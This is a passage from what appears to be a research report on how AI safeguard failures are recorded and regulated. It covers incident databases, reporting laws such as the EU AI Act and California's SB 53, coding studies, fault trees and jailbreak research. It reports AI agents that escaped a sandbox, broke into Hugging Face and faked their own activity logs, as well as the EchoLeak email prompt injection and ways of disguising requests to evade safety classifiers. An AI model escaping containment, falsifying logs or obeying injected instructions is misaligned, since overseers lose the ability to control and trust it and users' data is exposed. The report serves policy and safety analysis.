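Kumar and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to a different label, whether the agent itself acted, and get a usable answer. They were unsure of this label in 113 of the records. They found that 33 per cent of the events in which an agent acted caused real harm, and that this share could be as low as 27 per cent or as high as 42 per cent, depending on how the doubtful cases are settled. They judged the coverage of control outcomes too thin and left that field out of their quantitative analysis.

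The labels also lack an independent check. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see them while reviewing all 487 records, so the researchers do not report coder agreement. They disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that could have affected which events they collected and how they coded them.

### Which incidents become public

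Filling in all 390 unknowns would still not show how often safeguards fail, because people rarely report a safeguard that held. Imagine two companies that each receive 1,000 disguised requests for malware. One filters out 990 and publishes an account of the ten that got through. The other filters out 500 and publishes nothing. A public database would show ten bypasses at the first company and none at the second. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry makes companies with mature disclosure programmes more visible.

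Of the registry's 487 records, 199 are flaws reported through responsible disclosure, which usually means that a researcher warned the vendor before publishing, and 86 are research demonstrations. Five of these 285 records involved real harm, compared with 179 of the other 202, which are attacks in the wild or failures in which no attacker took part. Security researchers look for ways past protections, so the first group probably contains more bypasses than everyday use would produce. But the registry also leaves some bypasses out, because it excludes ordinary text-only jailbreaks unless a concrete security or safety control failed. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without knowing what the registry omits.

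A single publisher can change the results. Kumar and colleagues do most of their analysis on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. One independent research website supplied 75 of them, none of which involved real harm. Removing that site's records raises the share of events with real harm from 24 to 31 per cent, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40 per cent. The share of bypassed safeguards could also depend this much on who publishes.

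Miscalibration may be the category that outsiders miss most often. To recognise it, they need to know what a filter received and what result it returned, and usually only the operator has those logs. Sidhu and colleagues list the records that investigators need after an incident, including the documented safeguards, the register of accepted risks and the chain of approvals. Newspapers publish hardly any of this. But a government can demand it from the company, so legal reports could in principle supply what the databases lack.

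### Reports under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include those that employers use for hiring and those that control access to essential services. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

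Article 73 has a start date of 2 August 2026, but amendments have since postponed the rules for the systems it covers. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the amendments by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

In draft guidance on the duty to report serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) sought to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework wherever possible. The accompanying form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (European Commission, 2025), has tick boxes for the kind of harm and free-text boxes for what went wrong, what the provider did about it and the possible root causes. None of the boxes is specifically for safeguards. A provider could describe a missing approval step under root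 causes, but it could also just write "software error". The provider also has to state whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate, which might reveal a decision to accept the risk.

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, based on Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign this voluntary code agree to provide a root cause analysis, including any failures or circumventions of their measures against systemic risk. Of the reporting rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring developers to describe the state of a safeguard.

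Even so, the match with the three categories is only partial. "Circumventions" corresponds to bypassed safeguards, and "failures" presumably covers both miscalibrated safeguards and those that broke down. A safeguard that the developer never installed cannot fail or be circumvented, so a developer who reads the terms literally could leave it out. The root cause analysis may also arrive late. Signatories must describe the harm, the chain of events and their response in an initial report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but can leave the analysis for later reports. The final report is due 60 days after they resolve the incident.

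### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the amount of computing power used in training. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

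- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

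Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition. Illinois's SB 315 does too, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS.

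| Rule | What triggers a report | What the report has to contain about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | Nothing specific; free text on causes in the draft form |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Failures or circumventions of mitigations, for signatories of the Code |
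| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Nothing specific |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as in California | Little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena |

A Californian report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could meet these requirements without mentioning any safeguards. The public will see even less, because the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

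### When a weak safeguard is reportable by itself

In California, only the clause on deception applies before anyone has come to harm. It covers a bypass by an AI system but leaves out most other bypasses. It doesn't cover a user who jailbreaks a chatbot, because the deception has to come from the model. It also excludes an agent that openly uses a password against instructions, because that agent deceives nobody, and an agent that fools a customer's monitor instead of the developer's.

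A missing safeguard does not on its own meet SB 53's clause on deceptive subversion, because there is nothing for the model to subvert. A miscalibrated safeguard does not meet it either, because nothing deceived the safeguard. Suppose a developer discovers that its classifier has allowed detailed questions about growing pathogens for a month because an engineer set the threshold too high. If no harm has followed, SB 53 does not require a report. The lapse may still break the law without being a critical safety incident, because large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

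State legislators chose this narrow scope deliberately. One amendment to the bill, listed in a California State Assembly analysis, limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

The European definition is similar in that a missing or badly set safeguard becomes reportable only once it leads to one of the listed harms. The fundamental-rights provision is the closest to an exception, because a hiring tool that wrongly rejects applicants of one ethnicity may breach equality law without physically injuring anyone. But the provider would be reporting the breach, and the report would include the threshold that caused it only if the provider chose to mention it under causes.

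Government files built on these rules will therefore have their own bias. If California receives any reports of events without harm, they will all concern models that deceived their developers. Because the law does not require reports of near misses caused by missing or miscalibrated safeguards, a reader of the annual summary could conclude that near misses mostly come from deceptive models.

### The Hugging Face breach

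In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a sandbox during an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach was the first prominent test of SB 53, California's AI incident-reporting law. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

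Arnold and Llerena had already compared the breach with each part of the definition. Because the breach caused no deaths or injuries and limited financial damage, only the clause on deception could apply. They thought one could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to elicit what happened, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill in a closed environment. They considered materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. OpenAI had also turned off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, but under the statute that decision does not affect whether the incident was reportable.

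When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after Snow's statement, an independent investigation found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This is strong evidence of deception, but it does not settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports ought to produce this kind of information, so a law should not require a developer to establish it before a report is due.

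According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. An analyst labeling this incident therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own account for much of the most important information.

### Proposals for better reports

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that GovAI, a research organisation, published in September 2026, treats the breach as evidence of wider gaps. Its author, Zaheed Kara, notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara recommends that governments:

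- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
- require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

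Near-miss reports would reduce selection bias the most, because they would add some cases where one safeguard failed and another worked. Preserved data would help an investigator tell a bypass from a miscalibration if it included the filter's inputs and outputs.

Arnold and Llerena suggest widening what triggers a report to include events that demonstrate failures of safety or security, which could make a missing or miscalibrated safeguard reportable before it hurt anyone. They also want reports to cover how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether the company's monitoring caught the problem. To reduce the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports, they propose longer deadlines for less urgent events and allowing companies to anonymise and combine reports. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported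 in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

More detailed forms would still depend on companies answering candidly. A company that writes its own root cause analysis has a reason to say a safeguard was "circumvented" rather than "never installed", because that shifts blame from the company to an attacker or the model's behaviour. The Commission tries to reduce this incentive by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, leaves open whether that principle will hold in practice. Independent investigators with access to the logs could check the company's wording if their terms allowed them to examine the safeguards.

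## What studies of many incidents found about causes

Public databases seldom record which safeguards were running, but researchers have read many of their entries and labelled each one with a cause. These labels mostly don't show whether a safeguard was missing, bypassed or miscalibrated, so an analyst who wanted to count each kind would have to code the incidents again. Of the 48 cause labels used in four studies, six point to a single state, and for five of those six the state is "missing".

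### How the researchers coded the incidents

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Two of them practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and met to settle every disagreement. They could assign an incident more than one of their 14 "failure modes". When a report left it unclear whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed the worst case, as with a chatbot that persuaded its user to have a dog put down. Malicious use was the most common failure mode (198 incidents), followed by problematic data collection (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), and hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact (56).

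Hadan and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?*, studied 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024, all from the AIAAIC Repository. Two researchers coded a batch each week and compared notes. An incident could have several causes. Organisational causes, such as using people's data without informed consent, contributed to 117 incidents (58 per cent). Human causes contributed to 69, technical faults to 25, developers' decisions to 10 and governments to 8. The choice of incidents probably explains some of this pattern, because privacy complaints are often about what a company decided to do with data.

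*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor. The paper assigns each incident one primary failure mode, the one closest to the harm. The most common was violation of contextual norms (398 incidents), in which an AI system breaks expectations about safety or suitability for a child's age in the setting where people use it. Malicious use (228) and governance noncompliance (227) came next.

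In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 36 public incidents and 14 invented composites into six classes. The title refers to failures during which every measurement looks normal. In 19 of the 36 public incidents (53 per cent), no alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

### How often the coders agreed

Li et al. and Hadan et al. settled coding disagreements by discussion, and their descriptions of the method don't include the rate of agreement beforehand. The final dataset doesn't show whether two coders first agreed on nearly everything or on half of it.

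Jiao and colleagues measured agreement between coders on a random sample of 150 incidents. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. On failure modes, then, the coders disagreed about a third as often as chance would predict. The conventional threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and the researchers call their failure-mode findings provisional. Coders had most trouble separating contextual norm violations from governance noncompliance, and improper use from malicious use. Those pairs include the three most common labels in the study, so the ranking could change with different coders.

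Bajaj reports perfect agreement with a second annotator on 20 incidents. Cohen's kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* the rate expected by chance. Here *p* is 1.00 and *e* is 0.21, so kappa is 1.00. Agreement on 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound), but that rate would still give a kappa of about 0.82, so the small sample is not the main weakness.

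A bigger worry is that the incident descriptions seem to contain strong clues to the intended class. A keyword-matching program that Bajaj wrote matched 49 of the 50 labels, though Bajaj developed the keywords on the same incidents, so this result doesn't show that the program would work elsewhere. A coder who started from court files and news stories would have a harder job. The second annotator had also written one of the papers that Bajaj discusses as related work, as Bajaj discloses.

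### Translating causes into safeguard states

None of these researchers used the three categories, so matching their labels to the categories in the table below is an interpretation of their definitions, not one of their findings. A label counts as clean if its definition fits only one category, and as ambiguous if it could fit two. It counts as "none" if it describes something other than a protection or could fit all three. For Jiao and colleagues, the table covers the 11 failure modes they name in their discussion of the results.

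| Study | Clean | Ambiguous between two | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 14 labels | 1: lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (bypassed) | 3: failure of safety guardrails; improper use; undisclosed or unwelcome use | 10, including malicious use and hallucination |
| Hadan and colleagues, 17 labels | 3: platforms' lack of AI policy; lack of fail-safe measures; legal loophole (all missing) | 4: over-trusting AI; lack of informed consent; legal non-compliance; lack of data protection | 9, including abuse of AI tools, plus 1 label for "no information" |
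| Jiao and colleagues, 11 labels | 0 | 4: governance noncompliance; inadequate oversight; improper use; undisclosed use | 7, including contextual norm violation and malicious use |
| Bajaj, 6 labels | 2: safety and compliance; operational (both missing) | 1: evaluation | 3: model drift; infrastructure; integration |

In total, 6 labels are clear, 12 are ambiguous, 29 fit no category and 1 corresponds to "unknown". A second reader would probably classify a few differently. For instance, Li and colleagues' label for developers who fail to explain a model's limitations could fall under missing safeguards if a warning to users counts as a safeguard.

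So many labels don't match the three categories because they describe something other than the safeguard. "Malicious use", for example, describes the user's intention, so it covers both someone who makes a fake video with an unguarded app and someone who tricks a guarded one. May, Krüger and Leich (2024), in *SoK*, used even broader labels, sorting 240 safety and security incidents into misuse and misbehaviour. Hadan and colleagues come closer to the three categories with the label "deliberate bypassing of AI safeguards", but they treat it as a type of incident, not a cause. The label falls within a group of 62 deployment incidents, so it can apply to at most 31 per cent of their sample.

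The ambiguous labels often involve a check that a person did not make. Li and colleagues define improper use as using AI without properly reviewing its output, in work that requires a licence or must meet professional standards. The user bypassed the review if a rule required it, but the review was missing if no rule did. The digging permit in the cable accident was hard to classify for the same reason.

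Some categories that translate cleanly into this report's are less informative than they look. Bajaj's safety and compliance class covers outputs that break laws or policies. It counts as "missing" here because Bajaj writes that in these failures no verification layer stood between the output and its use. But the lack of a check means little unless there was an independent reason to expect one. Bajaj's distinction between two kinds of evaluation blindness is more useful. Blindness is "incidental" if a known monitor would have caught the failure but nobody had installed it, which is a missing safeguard. It is "structural" if no available signal could have revealed the failure, so there was no monitor to install.

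None of the 48 labels clearly matches "miscalibrated". The closest is Li and colleagues' "failure of safety guardrails", which covers a safety feature that "either produces a new problem or simply fails". The new problem could be over-refusal, but a feature that simply fails might have given a wrong verdict, broken down or let a disguised request through. Li and colleagues applied this label 13 times. They also warn that problems with guardrails may be under-reported, because companies have little reason to publicise what they find in development and testing.

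The labels are still mostly uninformative about safeguards when weighted by how often coders used them. Li and colleagues applied their labels 557 times, and 19 of those uses were clean, 116 ambiguous and 422 (76 per cent) uninformative. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, uninformative labels cover at least 77 per cent of the incidents. Finding out how common the three categories are will require going back to the incidents themselves.

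### Three incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues discuss three incidents in detail, and in each one the decisive control lay with a different organisation.

In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. The researchers coded this as malicious use. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users could not have protected them. The missing safeguard was a control at the company behind the app, such as a check that the person in a photograph had consented.

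In the second incident, a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversation with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. The incident is coded as overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design, meaning design that encourages people to treat a system as human. Jiao and colleagues list the lack of any route to crisis help among the contributing failures. The company that designed the conversations was responsible for providing one.

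In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. According to Jiao and colleagues, the procedure did not include a step for a person to confirm the detection before the armed response. They judge that the institution that deployed the detector had the decisive control, because its procedure made an ordinary software mistake dangerous.

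At least one safeguard in each of the three incidents could reasonably be labeled "missing". An official who recorded only that word would not know whether to contact the app's maker, the chatbot company or the school. A field for who could have installed the safeguard would fix this. Nobody knows how often it would be hard to determine who that was, because Jiao and colleagues did not code who the provider or the deployer was.

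The label also leaves out how long harm takes to build up. In the chatbot case, a filter that checks one message at a time could approve every message correctly while a harmful dependence developed over months. Under the definitions, such a filter was not missing, bypassed or miscalibrated, although a check on whole conversations was arguably missing. Jiao and colleagues make a similar point about companion apps. App stores set age ratings, providers ask users to state their age, and content policies ban sexual material involving minors. But children can lie about their age, the ratings don't control what happens inside the app, and reviewers assess single messages. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the safeguards exist but don't match the timescale of the harm or the people it affects. Tripod Beta's term "inadequate", for a barrier that worked as designed but could not prevent the harm,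 describes this better than any of the three categories.

The weapons detector presents a different complication because it is itself a safeguard. It blocked a harmless case, so if its cameras gave it an accurate picture, it was miscalibrated. Jiao and colleagues coded the incident as a general robustness and reliability failure, which would also fit a delivery robot that knocked somebody over. These datasets may therefore include miscalibrated safeguards that aren't labeled as such.

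### Classifying what led the agent to act

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a rival framework that begins with the agent instead of the protections around it. They divide the causes of an incident into three groups:

- System factors are choices the developer made before the task began. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
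- Contextual factors belong to the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page containing hostile instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. The agent may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly.

Ezell and colleagues illustrate the cognitive errors with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook an existing payment route, or fail to understand that subscriptions require repeated billing. It might decide to build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. They stress that these terms classify behaviour and do not imply a human-like mind.

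Classifying incidents by the state of the safeguard would leave out most of this. If a review step failed to catch the insecure card form, the analyst would label the review step and not learn why the agent built the form. The developer needs that explanation to make the error less common, which may take less work than catching it each time.

The framework classes both a missing filter and a filter that failed to detect an attack as problems with scaffolding, so an analyst can't tell from the category whether to build a protection or adjust one. The categories also overlap. An agent's reward function (the formula that scores its behaviour in training) is part of the system but also encodes the task, and Ezell and colleagues advise putting such factors in whichever category best suggests a correction. This is sensible for an investigator, but it would lower agreement between coders who had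 different corrections in mind.

The two approaches work well together on EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft then fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues identify the email as a contextual factor and the failure to detect the hostile input or the leaking output as a system factor. They could not determine from public information how Copilot's defences worked, so an analyst relying on their account would have to mark the state of the filter as "unknown". They also leave open whether the cognitive error was that Copilot failed to tell the hidden instructions from a trusted request, or that it recognised them and complied anyway.

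That distinction matters when the safeguard is the model's own trained caution. If the model obeyed hostile instructions because they were disguised, the attacker bypassed the safeguard, but the safeguard was miscalibrated if the model recognised the instructions as hostile and obeyed anyway. Ezell and colleagues suggest looking at the model's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a task, but caution that these do not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

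### Fault trees

Both frameworks allow several causes for one incident, but neither has a notation for how the causes combined. Engineers show this with fault trees, which put the harm at the top and the events that led to it on branches below. An AND gate means all the events beneath it had to occur, and an OR gate means any one of them was enough. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, recommends the method for finding the root causes of potential risks from AI systems.

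Li and colleagues describe incidents that fit an AND gate. When people submitted AI-generated falsehoods to a court, the model had to invent them and the user had to fail to verify them. They coded both hallucination and improper use, and judged that both were necessary for the harm. The tree can be written as

*harm = invention AND (missing OR bypassed OR miscalibrated OR broken down)*

where the terms in brackets are the possible states of the user's review. Engineers call the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm "minimal cut sets". This tree has four, each pairing the invention with one state of the review. With a second, independent safeguard there would be 4 × 4 = 16, and a database with one label per incident could not distinguish them.

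An analyst who draws the tree has to choose between explanations that a looser description can blur. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Bajaj first writes that the lawyer's review could not distinguish real cases from invented ones, which suggests a miscalibrated check. Bajaj later attributes the failure to a missing verification layer, which is a different branch of the tree, because the lawyer had not compared the citations with a legal database.

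Analysts usually use fault trees to predict failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) uses them to explain failures that have already happened, by applying a theory of causation from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. The theory is useful when an incident has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an intruder copies the same file through two unguarded connections at once. Guarding only one would not have prevented the leak, so asking whether the leak would have happened anyway identifies neither missing safeguard as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's approach lets the analyst vary the circumstances, for example by supposing that one connection was closed, in which case guarding the other would have prevented the leak. Both missing safeguards therefore contributed, and a record should list both.

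Building a fault tree requires knowing which events were necessary for an incident to occur, and most incident reports don't contain enough information to determine that. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed having language models read the reports and infer potential causes. Mylius wanted to apply root cause analysis from other industries to AI and combine the results across many incidents. The inferred causes are hypotheses. If a report never mentions filters, for example, a model's suggestion that one was probably absent is based on what usually happens, not on evidence about the incident.

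### Labels from language models

Mylius later built a tool that automatically labels the whole AI Incident Database and supplies the labels in MIT's AI Incident Tracker. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the tool calls a Claude model twice for each incident. The first call summarises the reports and assigns categories of risk and cause. The second rates the severity of the harm using only a structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision so that a person can trace mistakes.

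Spot-checks suggested that severity ratings from an early-2025 model differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on interpretation than in those that depend on numbers, so a model's labels for safeguard states, which also depend on interpretation, may be less reliable. Current models probably do better.

More recent evidence is encouraging but limited. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared the tool's labels with an expert consensus on ten incidents. MIT's *Incident Timeline* reports that the tool agreed with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agreed with each other, with details to follow in an article. That is reassuring only if the experts agree closely. If two experts reached an alpha of 0.67, as the coders of the child-related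 incidents did, a tool that matched them would still fall short of the usual standard for firm conclusions.

MIT's labels also do not include the state of a safeguard. A language model could cheaply add that label to every incident in the database, with a fluent justification for each. But it would need the same "unknown" option as a human coder, and somebody should test whether it uses that option when a report does not mention any protections.

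### A study that would test the three categories

None of the coding studies discussed here tested the three categories directly. The closest in design is *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), in which two researchers independently labelled all 874 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They worked in rounds of 100, resolved disagreements as they went, and could give an incident several labels. But they based the labels on developers' descriptions of AI failures, not on the state of a safeguard.

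A direct test could keep that design and change the labels. At least two coders who had no part in devising the categories would read the same sources without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, they would list the relevant safeguards and the reason for expecting each one, then label each safeguard as missing, bypassed, miscalibrated, broken down, knowingly forgone, working or unknown. They could use more than one label where the evidence supported it. The researchers would measure agreement between the coders before the coders discussed their answers.

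The coders should choose the safeguards themselves for half the incidents and judge safeguards named in advance by the researchers for the other half. If agreement were high only when the researchers chose, the definitions would be sound and the difficulty would lie in deciding which safeguard to judge. This seems likely, because the label in the Replit case changed with the choice of safeguard. Low agreement in both halves would be worse, because it would mean that people cannot apply the definitions consistently even to the same safeguard.

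Reports of agreement between coders would have to treat "unknown" separately. In an invented example, two coders label 100 safeguards and both mark the same 80 as unknown, which matches the 80 per cent of unknowns in the Agent Incident Registry. Each coder spreads the remaining 20 labels evenly over the three categories, and the two agree on only 10 of them. Over all 100 safeguards, agreement is 90 per cent and kappa is a respectable 0.71. On the 20 that they could classify, kappa is 0.25.

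At that proportion, a study would have to draw about 750 incidents at random from a source like the registry to get 150 with known outcomes, the number Jiao and colleagues used to measure agreement. The registry contains only 487. Researchers would do better to select well-documented incidents, such as those with a detailed postmortem or a court record. They could then measure whether people agree on the labels, but not how often each kind of failure occurs.

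Company logs could make incidents easier to classify. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs of each component, including the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails, and share them with investigators on request. But companies may not keep such logs for long. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected policy violation. If nobody noticed an incident for two months, it could be impossible to classify because the logs had been deleted.

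## What jailbreak experiments and misuse reports show

Unlike people who classify incidents from news reports, people who test jailbreaks know which safeguard was running and what input it received, and they can send the same request without the disguise to see what happens. Jailbreaks are written to get past safeguards, and the experiments mostly support classifying them as bypasses. But some jailbreaks succeed where no safeguard was operating, and much of the misuse that companies have caught involved requests that looked harmless individually.

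### Why safety training failed in 2023

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) give the best-known explanation of jailbreaks in *Jailbroken*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all since superseded, and proposed two reasons why safety training failed.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" proposes two reasons why jailbreaks work. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to understand text from an enormous and varied collection, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual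 form without having learned to refuse it in that form.

Wei and his co-authors built attacks based on both principles. They tested them on 32 harmful requests based on the companies' red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also tested the best attacks on another 317 harmful requests that GPT-4 had generated. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the requests, including all 32 from the red-teaming. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so the figures measure how often refusal failed but not how harmful the answers could have been.

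The researchers included a request among the 317 only if both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had refused to answer it in plain form. If either model then answered the disguised version, the attacker had bypassed that model's refusal training.

Competing objectives fit the "bypassed" label well, because the refusal training was operating and the attacker exploited another part of the training that conflicted with it. Mismatched generalisation looks more like a missing safeguard, since the model had never learned to refuse that kind of input. But by the test of the ordinary route, it can be either. Most people write to a chatbot in plain sentences, so an attacker who converts a request into a strange format has left the ordinary route and bypassed the safeguard. If the safety training barely covered a language, however, someone who asks a harmful question in that language because they speak it is still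 on the ordinary route, and for them the safeguard was missing. The same gap in training can therefore produce both labels, depending on whether the user left the ordinary route to reach it.

Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem, because scale does not resolve conflicting goals and may widen the gap between the requests a model can follow and those it has been trained to refuse. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

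Later evidence mostly supports this view. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model could resist individually, and reported that the combinations could still break through. A developer who checks each known attack separately may therefore overestimate how well a safeguard works. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards for the government, described results from a public attack competition. More capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak, and the large improvements came from companies that had invested specifically in robustness.

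The explanation is still a hypothesis, though. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it by relating attacks to the kinds of language used at each stage of a model's training, but also describes the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. An analyst can still classify a jailbreak as a bypass without knowing the mechanism.

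### How a disguise differs from a wrong threshold

The difference between bypass and miscalibration is easiest to see in a classifier's scores. In an invented example, a classifier checks one million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The scores of the 999,900 harmless ones follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of the harmful ones follow the same curve with a mean of 4. The operator can set the threshold at 3.09, which blocks 0.1 per cent of harmless conversations, or at a stricter 2.33, which blocks 1 per cent.

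If the harmful scores have mean *m* and the threshold is *t*, the classifier catches a share Φ(*m* − *t*) of the harmful conversations, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. At the higher threshold, it catches Φ(4 − 3.09), or 82 per cent. Now suppose users disguise all 100 harmful conversations, which lowers each score by 1.5.

| Threshold | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful ones caught, plain | Harmful ones caught, disguised |
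|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | about 1,000 | 82 | 28 |
| 2.33 | about 10,000 | 95 | 57 |

The disguise makes detection worse at every threshold. At 3.09, the classifier misses 72 disguised conversations. It would have missed 18 of them without the disguise, so those count as miscalibration. The other 54 are bypasses. To catch 82 disguised conversations, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.59, which would block about 56,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000.

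When harmful requests are not disguised, lowering the threshold from 3.09 to 2.33 catches 13 more harmful conversations and blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 700 for each one caught. The higher threshold is a mistake only if missing one harmful conversation is worse than wrongly blocking 700 harmless ones. Most people would probably accept that many wrongly blocked conversations to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude poem.

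This shows a weakness in the definition of a miscalibrated safeguard. The definition applies to the 18 missed conversations even if 3.09 is the best threshold available, so an analyst can correctly label one of those incidents "miscalibrated" when the operator has nothing to correct.

A classifier can also have the wrong target. Suppose its developers wanted to stop dangerous biology but trained it mainly to recognise the names of famous pathogens. A plainly worded request about an obscure but equally dangerous pathogen would get a low score, and lowering the threshold would mostly block more harmless conversations about famous ones. In a single log entry, this looks the same as a successful disguise, because a harmful conversation got a low score in both cases. The only way to tell them apart is to score a plainly worded version of the request, which will still get a low score if the classifier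 has the wrong target.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of both errors for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules called the "constitution".

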